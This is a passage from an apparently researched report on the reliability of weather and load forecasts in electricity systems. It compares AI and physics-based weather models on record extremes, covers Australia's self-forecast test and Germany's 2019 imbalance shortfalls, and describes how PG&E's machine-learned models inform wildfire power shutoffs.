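| Wind | 53,345 | Too weak | Wind output too low, or a storm shutdown missed |

Both temperature errors are in the dangerous direction for a system operator. They grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. For cold records, HRES's error stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. For heat and wind, HRES tended to underestimate the event, but much less than the AI models did.

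Scoring only record-breaking days can favour a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. They repeated the test on cases that both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast as records, and got a similar result.

Their explanation is that a neural network mostly interpolates between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws still hold in conditions nobody has recorded. The same distribution shift hurt PJM's load models, but here it affects the weather forecasts that load models use as input. If a utility feeds such a forecast into boosted trees, which also extrapolate poorly, the two errors will tend to add up.

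### The reply from newer models

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, said that the three AI models belonged to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Each gives a single forecast, while newer models give a range of outcomes.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with HRES was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to be 0°F or 10°F, its best forecast is 5°F, even if 5°F is unlikely. HRES is a single simulation, so it can predict either extreme. When researchers then select the days that turned out extreme, the averaged forecast is bound to look too moderate.

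They instead compared ensemble forecasts for 2022, up to five days ahead, from two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction for its past errors. The comparison included forecasts of record heat.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
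| Physics-based, uncorrected | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was also 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The corrected physics ensemble predicted record heat too often, so its score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

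This answers much, but not all, of the earlier study. Averaging should matter least in forecasts a few hours ahead, when the possible outcomes are close together, yet Zhang and colleagues found the AI models furthest behind at that range. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but they claim that this does not currently make the newer models worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat.

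The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. The study used ECMWF's operational analysis, which shares fewer than half of its 2022 heat records with ERA5. Against ERA5, the two Google models lost most of their lead and were sometimes worse. Against 5,778 weather stations they did better again, but they still missed 50–52% of records, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. A utility whose load depends on temperatures in a few cities should give the station results more weight, but it should not use these models in place of reserve, because they miss at least half of the records.

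The study covers one year and no cold records, so it cannot show what would happen in another storm like Winter Storm Elliott. There is little evidence on individual cold spells, but some of it favors AI models. In conference slides, Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that summer's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

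For extreme heat, the Google models' advantage in the 2022 test was greatest at 12 hours, at about 30%, and fell to 14–18% at five days. This also complicates Google's case for its product. At the Santee Cooper announcement, Google's Raiford Smith said that physics-based forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy quickly.

An energy forecaster can easily throw away the benefit of an ensemble. Google offers the average of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble as a separate product for users who want a single forecast, and averaging mutes the extremes again. It also biases the load forecast on hot days. Suppose load rises by PJM's 400 MW per degree up to 80°F and its 2,600 MW per degree above that, and the temperature is equally likely to be 75°F or 85°F. A load model given the average, 80°F, will predict too little. Relative to load at 80°F, the expected load is

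$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-5 \times 400) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 \times 2{,}600) = 5{,}500 \text{ MW}$$

higher. The remedy is to run the load model once for each forecast in the ensemble and average the loads, or take a high quantile of them.

### Five degrees too warm

Santee Cooper's figures show what a cold-weather error could cost. Tami Wilson, its chief financial officer, said that one degree of forecast error changes the power it needs by about 100 MW. If the forecast for a freezing morning is 20°F and the temperature turns out to be 15°F, the load forecast is too low by

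$$5°\text{F} \times 100 \text{ MW per °F} = 500 \text{ MW}.$$

Wilson put the cost at up to $100,000 an hour for each degree on the coldest days, so this error could cost $500,000 an hour. Six such hours would cost $3 million, as much as the utility hopes to save in a year. The cost could be higher, since a larger purchase may raise the price, and in a regional cold spell there may be no power to buy.

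Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* reports that any savings at Santee Cooper would go directly to customers. Because the utility has no shareholders to absorb losses, customers would presumably also pay for forecast errors.

### When a supplier changes its model

An AI weather model's forecasts can get worse even when no one changes the model. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the analysis that its AI model, AIFS, starts from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, in tests before the launch, the new analysis raised the existing AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%. The upgrade improved the physics-based forecasts, but AIFS had learned the characteristics of the old analysis.

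ECMWF caught the problem and released a retrained AIFS on the same day. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that they had only five months of data from the new system for retraining, and that December was the only northern winter month. The retrained model did better with the new analysis than the old model would have. But when they scored each model against its own analysis, the retrained model's Arctic temperature errors were up to 30% larger than those of the old model with the old analysis. The difference was smaller when they scored the models against observations.

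The new version's first northern hemisphere winter in operation is 2026–27. ECMWF advised users to examine only test data from 14 April onwards, so they had four weeks of spring weather to check before the switch. Because the model is public, a utility with enough expertise could also run it on past cold days.

Google's models also depend on ECMWF. Google's *Model deprecation* warned that WeatherNext 2 might lose some accuracy after the May upgrade and gave no date for a fix. Less than four months later, Google Cloud announced the Santee Cooper project without mentioning the warning. A sensible acceptance test for the utility would therefore use only forecasts issued after 12 May, with a separate stress test on earlier cold days.

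Google released a successor, WeatherNext 3, on the day of that announcement (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). It uses live satellite images, trains directly on weather-station readings and forecasts temperature every hour on a 5 km grid, compared with every six hours on a 25 km grid for WeatherNext 2. These changes should help with local extremes and reduce the dependence on ECMWF, though they don't remove it. Santee Cooper would have to test the new model separately before switching.

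### What the suppliers disclaim

If a bad weather forecast costs a utility money, the supplier's terms will probably prevent the utility from recovering much. ECMWF's *Use of data accessed via this service* excludes all liability for errors in its open data and for losses from using them. Companies that build services on the data must pass the disclaimer on to their own customers. The terms do not distinguish between AI and physics-based models, so a utility gains no legal protection by choosing a physics-based one.

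Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) cover its free forecast data. They make the user solely responsible for deciding whether the data are suitable, and require anyone publishing findings to state that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". Even if Google is negligent, they cap its total liability at $500, which is less than the error in the example above costs in four seconds.

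Customers that run WeatherNext 2 on Google's cloud fall under the Google Cloud terms instead, and a utility the size of Santee Cooper may have negotiated its own terms. Google still describes WeatherNext as experimental and tells users never to rely on it as their only source where life and property are at stake. If a utility had no other forecast when a failure occurred, a regulator could reasonably ask why it ignored that advice.

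These disclaimers are defensible because ECMWF gives its open data away and cannot know how each user will apply it. If it were liable for every utility's losses, it would probably stop publishing. The utility knows its own exposure and can buy reserve. But the supplier knows far more about the model's weaknesses, so it should at least disclose them and give notice of changes.

### What the user can check

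ECMWF publishes known faults in its AI forecasting system, AIFS. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that AIFS Single, which produces one forecast, smooths out small-scale extremes, underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones and predicts partial cloud too often when the sky is clear or overcast. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the ensemble's spread is on average too wide for several variables. An operator that sized its reserve directly from that spread would hold more than it needed.

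An energy forecaster should store every weather forecast as issued, with the model version, and score it against the weather stations that matter for its load, separately for very cold and very hot days. If it buys forecasts from a commercial vendor, the contract should require the vendor to give notice when it changes its underlying model. ECMWF requires the same attribution wording for IFS and AIFS, so the attribution would not show that a vendor had switched from one to the other.

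Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physics-based and AI models in parallel. This helps an operator when the two disagree. If the AI model forecasts 20°F and the physics-based model forecasts 15°F, Santee Cooper can see a possible 500 MW shortfall a day or more ahead. Suppose it can buy the extra power in advance for $200 per megawatt-hour, against $1,000 on the spot market, and cannot resell what it does not use. Covering the shortfall would then cost $100,000 per hour in advance or $500,000 per hour on the spot market. Buying in advance has the lower expected cost if the chance of a shortfall is above 20%, the ratio of those two costs. The utility should therefore buy if it gives the colder forecast a 30% chance of being right, even though it believes the AI forecast is more likely.

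Adding a second AI forecast would give less protection than adding a physics-based one, because the AI models in the record-weather study tended to be wrong about the same events. ECMWF's physics-based forecast is not fully independent of AIFS, since both start from the same analysis. A better check is a physics-based forecast from another centre that makes its own analysis, such as the US National Weather Service. That forecast can also be wrong, as ERCOT found in 2022, so agreement between the forecasts does not justify removing the margin for extreme cold.

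## Australia and Germany: charging market participants for their forecast errors

Weather suppliers exclude almost all liability, so the cost of a bad forecast usually stays with whoever relied on it. The Australian and German electricity markets make this explicit by charging participants for their forecast errors. An Australian wind or solar farm may replace the market operator's forecast of its output with its own, but only if its forecast passes a test. The farm then pays when its deviations strain the grid. Germany has no such test and relies on imbalance charges. In June 2019 those charges were so far below the market price that companies could profit from being short of power, and on three days the German system was short by several thousand megawatts.

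### Australia's test for self-forecasts

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) sets a new output target for each plant every five minutes. For a wind or solar farm, it needs a forecast of what the farm could produce five minutes later without grid limits. AEMO has separate forecasting systems for wind and solar, and both combine statistical models with weather forecasts from several providers.

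In 2018, AEMO and ARENA, a government agency that funds renewable energy, started a trial of forecasts supplied by the farms, and eleven participants reported results. Since 2019, approved self-forecasts have been able to replace AEMO's, but only for the next five minutes, according to WattClarity's *The Semi-Scheduled Category*. Many farms buy their self-forecasts from specialist vendors, which often use machine-learned models. AEMO deals only with the farm, which is responsible for the forecasts its vendor sends.

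AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out the test.

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Initial trial | At least 8 weeks of live forecasts; after a failure, AEMO adds a week at a time, up to 16 |
| Punctuality | In at least 95% of intervals, the forecast arrives 10 seconds or more before the interval starts |
| Usable data | At least 60% of intervals |
| Accuracy | Mean absolute error and root mean squared error both no higher than those of AEMO's forecast |
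| Weekly review | The same accuracy standard, over at least one of the last 1, 4 or 8 weeks |
| Gross errors | The control room can suspend the forecast immediately |

During the trial, AEMO receives the forecasts in its live system but does not act on them, which is a form of shadow running. It ignores solar farms' night-time forecasts, because any model can correctly forecast zero output at night.

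The data requirement exists because grid constraints sometimes keep a farm's output below what it could produce, and that output cannot then be used to check the forecast. AEMO counts such an interval only if the farm sends a reliable reading of what it could have produced, so some of the evidence comes from the farm whose forecast is being assessed. AEMO lowered the requirement from 80% to 60% of intervals in January 2022. AEMO (2022) reported that this reduced delays in approving forecasts, but it also lets AEMO approve a forecast on less evidence.

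The eight-week trial is shorter than the IEA Wind guide's rule of thumb of 90 to 120 days, and only a forecast that keeps failing is tested for that long. A failed forecast is also reassessed every week and enters service the first time it passes. A forecast slightly worse than AEMO's could therefore pass by luck.

The weekly review should eventually catch it, but the review is lenient too. A forecast that has been worse than AEMO's over eight weeks stays in use if it was at least as good in the latest week. AEMO allows this so that a farm that has just improved its model does not have to wait two months for the average to recover, but it also means a poor forecast can return after one easy week.

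Rare, large errors can also get through. Suppose AEMO's forecast for a wind farm has a root mean squared error of 4 MW and the farm's own has 3.7 MW. The self-forecast is then wrong by 50 MW for a whole hour, or twelve of the 16,128 intervals in eight weeks. Its error over the period rises to only

$$\sqrt{3.7^2 + \frac{12 \times 50^2}{16{,}128}} \approx 3.9 \text{ MW},$$

so it still passes. The protection against such an hour is the control room, which can switch to AEMO's forecast without contacting the farm first.

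The procedure does not require a new eight-week trial when a farm changes its model. AEMO expects the farm to have already tested the new model and to label its forecasts with a model number, but it scores only the farm's overall forecast. A retrained model can therefore go into use after only the farm's own tests.

On 28 February 2023, AEMO resumed suspending self-forecasts that failed the review. WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance* had predicted many suspensions, partly because AEMO's own forecasts had improved by more than 10%, which raised the standard, but suspensions did not surge. Either most self-forecasts had also improved, or the review was too lenient to remove the poor ones.

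### Paying for deviations from the target

A farm with an approved forecast can still be charged. AEMO pays some plants for regulation, which means continuously adjusting their output to hold the grid's frequency steady. On 8 June 2025 it replaced "Causer Pays", its scheme for recovering the cost, with a new method and added frequency performance payments. AEMO (2025) describes these payments as zero-sum, with participants whose deviations harm the frequency paying those whose deviations help.

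The calculation described in AEMO (2025) uses readings taken every four seconds to measure how far each plant was from its dispatch level and whether the deviation helped. It prices the helpful contributions according to the cost of regulation in each five-minute interval. Households and other small customers have no such readings, so they share the remaining deviation in proportion to the energy they use. AEMC's *Final determination clarifies the process for allocation of FPP and regulations costs* (2025) adjusted two definitions for this group before the scheme began.

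The payment depends on how a forecast error affects the grid, not on how accurate the forecast was. Suppose a wind farm forecasts 80 MW, receives a target of 80 MW and produces 70 MW. If the frequency is low because the system is short of power, the farm has made the shortage worse and pays. If the frequency is high, the same error helps correct it, and the farm earns money.

This may give a farm's operator a reason to submit a forecast it does not believe. If the operator expects the frequency to be low, it can forecast less than the farm will produce, so that the farm exceeds its target and appears to help correct the frequency. WattClarity reported that, under the old scheme, some self-forecasts appeared to be set too high or too low at times to reduce regulation costs. The incentive remains under the new scheme because it also rewards helpful deviations.

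The accuracy test limits this kind of bias without preventing it. If AEMO's root mean squared error is 4 MW and the farm's honest forecast has 3.6 MW, the farm can add a constant bias of

$$\sqrt{4^2 - 3.6^2} \approx 1.7 \text{ MW}$$

and still match AEMO on that measure. A better check would be whether the farm's errors tend to help the frequency more often than chance would explain.

The payment system failed on its first day. *The commencement of Frequency Performance Payments (FPP)* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces the notice in which AEMO said it would use default factors to recover regulation costs for the affected intervals and would make no performance payments for them.

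### Balancing groups in Germany

EU law has a more general rule that makes the user of a forecast responsible for its errors. Article 5 of the 2019 electricity regulation makes all market participants responsible for the imbalances they cause, with exceptions including some small renewable plants. A participant can pass this responsibility to another company by contract.

In Germany, each participant belongs to a balancing group, an account of all the electricity its members feed into the grid and take out. The company responsible for the group must balance it in every quarter-hour and pays an imbalance charge for any shortfall. The charge does not depend on how the company got its forecast. If a vendor's model caused the shortfall, the company still pays the full charge and can only try to recover the money under its contract with the vendor.

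Germany's four grid operators jointly keep the system in balance and pass on the cost through a single national imbalance price. The same price applies to shortfalls and surpluses. When the system is short, a group that is also short pays the price, and a group with a surplus receives it.

### Three days in June 2019

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany's electricity shortfall exceeded the reserve that the grid operators had ready. The worst moment was shortly before noon on 12 June, when the system was about 9,700 MW short and the operators had 2,898 MW of reserve, according to *Beschluss BK6-19-217* (2019), a ruling by the German energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The operators also had to cut off industrial customers with interruptible contracts, buy electricity on the exchange and get help from neighbouring countries.

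The grid operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), published in July, attributes the imbalances to the weather and the way companies traded. On 6 and 12 June, a fast-moving area of low pressure with thunderstorms made wind and solar output hard to predict. Most of the forecast error was in wind output, and a smaller part was in solar.

The system was still far short of power on 25 June, although there was no comparable forecast error that day. This is the strongest evidence that the weather was not the whole explanation. *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, the German federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, put the capacity still available in the market that day at 7 GW, so companies could have bought the power they lacked.

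On 12 June, the main exchange, EPEX Spot, closed its short-term market for maintenance at 9:00 and did not reopen it until 10:45. The grid operators wrote that this left traders with little chance to correct their forecast errors there, although they could still trade directly with one another. The regulator considered the closure largely irrelevant because EPEX had announced it in advance and it ended before the peak. But by the regulator's own account, the shortfall had exceeded the reserve since about 10:00, so the closure may have contributed to the first 45 minutes of the shortage, though it cannot explain why the shortage lasted until 16:00.

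The regulator concluded that unavoidable forecast errors alone could not explain the size or duration of the shortfalls. It then looked at what companies had to pay for being short.

### The charge for a 20 MW error

Suppose a company sold 100 MW of wind power for the quarter-hour from 11:45 to 12:00 on 12 June, but its turbines produced only 80 MW. It was short by 20 MW for a quarter of an hour, or 5 megawatt-hours (MWh). The imbalance price was €376.57 per MWh, so its charge was

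$$20 \text{ MW} \times 0.25 \text{ h} \times \text{€}376.57 \approx \text{€}1{,}883.$$

The highest price on the exchange for the same quarter-hour was €1,300 per MWh. A company that noticed its error late and bought the missing electricity at that price would have paid €6,500, which is €4,617 more than if it had done nothing. A company with no electricity could have sold 5 MWh at the same price, delivered nothing, paid the charge and kept the €4,617.

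Few trades can have reached the maximum price, but around the peak even the average price of quarter-hour contracts was well above the imbalance price. Traders could also estimate the imbalance price in advance from public data, and some firms sold that estimate as a service.

Two rules should have prevented this. One kept the imbalance price from falling below an average exchange price when the system was short. But it used the price of full-hour contracts, which was only €114.05, while companies were correcting their positions with quarter-hour contracts.

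The other rule added a surcharge of 50%, with a minimum of €100 per MWh, whenever the operators called on more than 80% of their reserve. It applied in the example above, where the price would otherwise have been about €251. However, it applied in only ten of the 24 quarter-hours between 10:00 and 16:00. The operators' extra measures had reduced the reserve they needed to call on, which switched the surcharge off during the emergency.

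An earlier reform had also lowered the charge. On 17 October 2017, some reserve providers bid €77,777 per MWh, and the imbalance price reached €24,455 per MWh. At that price, the same 5 MWh error would have cost about €122,000. To protect companies from such prices, the regulator made providers compete on the price of the energy they supplied as well as on the price of standing ready. This lowered energy prices, as intended, and the imbalance price fell with them.

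### The regulator's cases

In April 2020, the regulator found that Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy had failed to manage their balancing groups properly (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020). It ruled that a company may not include electricity it does not have in its generation forecast, or manage its group by watching the balance of the whole system while ignoring what its own plants are producing. These rules punish false forecasts and the failure to use available information, but not the use of an inaccurate model.

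The finding was equivalent to a warning. Only the grid operators could take the stronger step of cancelling a company's balancing contract.

In the consultation on new rules, Statkraft argued that companies should help to keep the system in balance rather than always balance their own group. EU law partly supports this, because it requires companies to strive to be balanced or to help the system to be balanced. The argument is reasonable for a company with a surplus on a day when the system is short, but it cannot justify a shortfall on such a day.

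Bundesnetzagentur also searched more than 100 million pieces of data for market manipulation and announced cases against three companies over 21 trading situations (*Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances*, 2020). In October 2021 it fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax €175,000. According to its *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021), both had offered electricity that they neither had nor intended to obtain. The fines were still open to appeal.

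The evidence of intent included severe shortfalls in the companies' balancing groups and an exchange price that was predictably higher than the imbalance price. Without such evidence, a deliberate shortfall looks the same as a bad forecast. Companies that keep their forecasts and record when they received them can therefore defend themselves much better.

The fines may not have been much of a deterrent, and the regulator took more than two years to impose them. At the widest price gap on 12 June, about €923 per MWh, a company would earn €200,000 by selling 217 MWh that it did not have. That is about 108 MW in each of eight quarter-hours, and the regulator counted eight situations in Energi Danmark's case. Actual gaps were probably narrower, so the profit on that volume would have been smaller.

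### How the imbalance price works now

The regulator adopted three measures in December 2019, according to *German grid agency strengthens supply security after strains in June* (Eriksen, 2019). They covered the duty to balance, the surcharge and the reporting of meter data, which had taken up to six weeks to reach the grid operators.

The proposed duty to balance required companies to submit a balanced schedule at least 15 minutes before delivery. bne (2019), a trade association, objected that some forecast errors cannot be recognised that early. Errors caused by a sudden thunderstorm are an example. A company can only correct the errors it knows about, and the charge has to cover the rest.

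From February 2020, the surcharge depended on the total balancing the operators had to do, instead of the amount of reserve they called on. This closed the gap that had stopped the surcharge from applying in June 2019. But it would not have changed the price in the example, where the surcharge already applied, and the regulator acknowledged that the change alone would not have removed the opportunity for profit.

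The more important change came in May 2020, when Bundesnetzagentur's *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) tied the imbalance price mainly to quarter-hour contracts and added a safety margin. When the system is short, the imbalance price is now meant to stay above the exchange price. Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung BK6-20-345* (2021) later approved changes to the scarcity component, the part of the price that penalises very large imbalances.

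Amprion's *Modellbeschreibung der reBAP Berechnung ab 08.12.2022* (2022) describes the formula in use since December 2022. The formula keeps the scarcity component and the link to exchange prices, and applies the EU's harmonised method for settling imbalances.

Companies may still be able to profit from selling power they don't deliver, because the imbalance price is based on an average and some trades are made well above it. Suppose quarter-hour contracts trade at an average of €600 per MWh and the margin raises the imbalance price to €750. A company that sells at €1,300 without delivering makes €550 per MWh. However, this is riskier than it was in 2019, and the ban on market manipulation still applies.

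### Do charges lead to better forecasts?

The economic case for imbalance charges is that companies will invest in forecasting if errors cost them money. APG, the Austrian grid operator, makes this argument for linking the imbalance price to the exchange price, and says the link should also encourage companies to monitor and control their plants in real time.

For a company that is going to be short, the value of knowing this in advance is the imbalance price minus the price at which it can still buy. On 12 June 2019, a company that foresaw its shortfall early enough to buy at the hourly average would have saved

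$$\text{€}376.57 - \text{€}114.05 = \text{€}262.52$$

per MWh. If it found out late and could buy only at €1,300, it would have lost €923 per MWh by correcting the error. The charge therefore rewarded early accuracy but discouraged companies from acting on late information, which is usually the most accurate. The 2020 reform should have fixed most of this.

There is little direct evidence that charges improve forecasts. The clearest measured improvement in Australia, of more than 10%, was in AEMO's own forecasts, but AEMO does not pay the charges. That improvement may have come from competition with self-forecasts or from ordinary technical progress.

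Even a charge that removes the profit from being short can be too low. The imbalance price starts from the cost of the energy used to balance the system, which does not include the risk of a blackout. Suppose a severe shortage has a 5% chance of forcing the operators to disconnect customers, at a cost of €10,000 for each missing MWh. The expected harm would be €500 per MWh, more than the €377 that companies paid. The regulator rejected holding enough reserve for days like those in June 2019 as extremely inefficient, so it relies on the charge to prevent such days.

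The charge can also be too high. At the 2017 price, a small retailer with an ordinary forecast error could have faced a ruinous bill for one quarter-hour. A high price also tends to favour large companies, whose errors partly cancel out across many plants and customers.

This cancelling depends on the errors being independent, as when an operator like ERCOT averages several weather forecasts. The same formula, multiplied by the number of companies, gives the total error instead of the average. For 50 wind farms with errors of 10 MW each, the total is about 71 MW if the errors are independent and about 280 MW if their correlation is 0.3. The individual forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but the system needs almost four times as much reserve in the second. Companies that use the same weather data tend to make the same mistakes, and a storm front like the one on 12 June affects many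 wind farms at once.

Both countries' charges depend partly on whether a company's error adds to everyone else's or offsets it. A German company with a surplus at noon on 12 June received €376.57 for each extra MWh, and an Australian farm can earn money when its error offsets the others. A forecast is therefore worth more to a company if it is wrong at different times from its competitors' forecasts than if it is equally accurate but wrong at the same times. But a company cannot easily buy such a forecast, because it seldom knows which weather data its competitors use.

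AEMO is in a better position to detect shared errors because it receives every self-forecast, along with the number of the model that produced it. Its test scores each farm separately, so fifty farms with the same vendor could all pass and then all miss the same storm. But AEMO could also calculate how strongly the errors of different farms are correlated and hold more reserve when many farms depend on similar models.

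## California: reviewing the models that help decide when to cut power

In dry, windy weather, California's utilities switch off power lines that might throw sparks if a branch hit them or a wire broke. Machine-learned models of outages and ignitions help them decide where to use these public safety power shutoffs. Forecast errors in the German or Australian market cost somebody money, but an error in these models can leave a town without power for no benefit, or leave a line switched on that then starts a fire. The state requires utilities to document and test their wildfire models. However, the consultants who reviewed the best-known wildfire modelling, at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), examined the model used to plan repairs but not the one used to guide shutoffs.

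### From a weather forecast to a shutoff

PG&E supplies electricity to northern and central California. Its weather model forecasts wind, temperature and the dryness of vegetation for each of the next 129 hours. PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026) describes three machine-learned models that turn this forecast into a probability of catastrophic fire.

The first estimates the chance of a power outage in each hour and each cell of 0.7 square kilometres. PG&E trained it on every hour since 2008, with inputs such as wind, tree height, pole age and the location's past outages. It is a classifier, which means that it gives a separate probability for each cause of outage, and PG&E adds these up. The second model estimates the chance that an outage starts a fire. The third, the Fire Potential Index, estimates the chance that a fire becomes large or catastrophic, and PG&E trained it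 on satellite records of past fires. PG&E multiplies the results:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{outage}) \times P(\text{ignition} \mid \text{outage}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{ignition})$$

Suppose the three probabilities for one cell and one hour are 2%, 1% and 5%. Their product is only 1 in 100,000, but if 200 cells stay at that risk for ten hours, the chance of a catastrophic fire is about 2%. Multiplying also compounds errors. If each of the three estimates is half what it should be, the product is one-eighth of the correct value.

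According to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2025), PG&E considers a shutoff only where wind and dryness meet minimum conditions. In those areas, any one of three findings can make a power line a candidate for shutoff: a high probability of catastrophic fire, simulations in which a fire would spread fast and burn intensely, or dangerous trees and faulty equipment that crews have not yet dealt with. Technosylva, a wildfire-modelling company, runs over 100 million of these simulations for PG&E each day. They account for ignitions that the probability models can hardly predict, such as those caused by an animal touching a line.

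To set its guidance values, PG&E ran the models over more than 30 years of past weather. It compared the size and frequency of the shutoffs the models would have triggered with the historical fires they would have flagged. This is a sensible way to choose thresholds, but it is weaker evidence that they will work, because the models were trained on some of the same years.

PG&E then compares the harm of cutting each line with the harm of leaving it on. For a potential fire, its tool scores deaths and the cost of burned buildings. For the shutoff, it scores deaths, lost hours of supply and financial cost, with extra weight for vulnerable customers. A ratio of fire harm to shutoff harm above one favours the shutoff.

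The tool's simulated fires burn for only eight hours, which PG&E admits can significantly understate the damage, so the company's meteorologists may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one. The tool may also overstate the expected harm from a fire, because the inputs PG&E lists do not include the chance that one starts. If the tool leaves this out, it compares the certain harm of a shutoff with the harm from a fire that will probably never happen. With a 1% chance of ignition, a ratio of 50 would fall to 0.5 once that chance was counted.

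A PG&E officer makes the final decision on whether to cut power. Twelve hours before the planned shutoff, the company's staff start to rely on live observations instead of forecasts. The lead meteorologist also considers warnings from federal agencies and briefs the officer.

On 20 January 2025, PG&E cut power to 583 customers in Kern County and gave the last all-clear about 23 hours later. All six lines involved had a ratio above one. Gusts reached nearly 45 miles per hour, but inspectors found no damage to the lines.

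### Needless shutoffs, missed fires and the base rate

Even on a dangerous day, most lines will not start a fire, so most shutoffs do not prevent one. Finding no damage therefore does not mean that the January shutoff was a mistake.

The base rate is how often an event happens overall. PG&E has about 50,000 km of overhead line in areas that the state classes as a high fire threat, or 500,000 stretches of 100 metres. Suppose 100 of these stretches start a fire during the 183 days from June to November. The chance that a given stretch does so on a given day is

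$$\frac{100}{500{,}000 \times 183} \approx \frac{1}{900{,}000}.$$

A model that always predicted "no fire" would be right 99.9999% of the time and would be useless.

The base rate is higher in a dry windstorm, but still low. Suppose a storm threatens 1,000 sections of line, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire. A shutoff costs customers $0.5 million per section, and a fire costs $500 million. With a strict threshold, the model catches 40% of fires and wrongly flags 1% of the safe sections. With a loose threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%. (All these figures are invented.)

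| Policy | Sections cut | Cut sections that would have started a fire | Cost of shutoffs | Expected cost of fires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut nothing | 0 | – | $0 | $500m | $500m |
| Strict threshold | about 10 | 3.8% | $5m | $300m | $305m |
| Loose threshold | about 101 | 0.8% | $50m | $100m | $150m |
| Cut everything | 1,000 | 0.1% | $500m | $0 | $500m |

The loose threshold is the cheapest, even though more than 99% of the sections it cuts would have been fine with the power on. A regulator therefore cannot judge a model by the share of its shutoffs that proved unnecessary. Which threshold is cheapest also depends heavily on what a shutoff costs, and at $5 million per section it would be the strict one.

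Such models are often scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case in which the event happened above a random case in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The invented model above would score about 0.93. PG&E reports an average of 0.72 across causes for its outage model, and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. It does not say whether it kept the test hours out of the training data, and it gives no score for the ignition model or for the three models combined.

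The outage model is much easier to validate than the ignition model. PG&E has about 70 sustained outages on an ordinary day and more than 1,000 on its worst day in a typical year, according to its slides on outage prediction (PG&E, 2026). Ignitions are far rarer, and during a shutoff nobody can observe which lines would have started a fire. ERCOT had a similar problem with its load records from February 2021, when it was disconnecting customers.

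Damage found on power lines after a shutoff gives partial evidence of whether the shutoff prevented fires. After a 2019 shutoff that affected about a million customers, inspectors found 550 cases of wind damage that could have started fires, according to Energy Central's *Rising Fire Risk Prompts Utilities to Deliberately Cut Power*. PG&E sometimes simulates the fires such damage might have caused. In one simulation, a broken wire found after a shutoff led to a 4,700-acre fire in an area with 86 buildings. The damage shows that the danger was real, but counting cases of it overstates the number of fires prevented, because many would not have ignited anything.

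### What the state requires of a wildfire model

California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, known as Energy Safety, reviews the wildfire mitigation plans that utilities must file. Energy Safety (2025) adopted its guidelines for the 2026–2028 plans in February 2025, and utilities have to follow them. The main requirements for risk models are these:

| Requirement | What the utility has to show |
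|---|---|
| Documentation | The model's purpose, inputs, assumptions and limits |
| Verification | The software performs the intended calculation |
| Validation | The predictions agree well enough with real events |
| Calibration | How the utility adjusted the model to fit observations |
| Sensitivity analysis | How far the results move when inputs or assumptions change |
| Independent review | Someone other than the builders has checked the work |

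A model can pass verification and fail validation. PG&E's software might multiply its three probabilities correctly while one of them is badly wrong.

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) follows this pattern, with separate sections on data quality, verification, validation and calibration in the documentation of its planning model. PA Consulting reviewed the model and found that it met the previous guidelines, for 2023–2025. The review is useful assurance that the evidence exists and that an outsider has read it. It is weaker evidence of accuracy than AEMO's test in Australia, which gives each forecast a score to beat.

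Energy Safety's *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans (WMP)* records that it rejected SDG&E's plan in June 2025 and ordered the company to resubmit it. The same week, Energy Safety told PG&E to fix faults in its plan, including missing inspection targets and vague goals for managing vegetation, or risk denial. Energy Safety approved PG&E's revised plan in February 2026. Approval covers the whole programme of inspections, tree work and repairs, so it does not certify that a particular model is accurate.

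The filing schedule is also changing. Under the amended state law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, utilities must file a plan at least every four years and, from 2027, a preliminary plan tied to their rate request. This should make it easier to ask whether a model justifies a utility's proposed spending.

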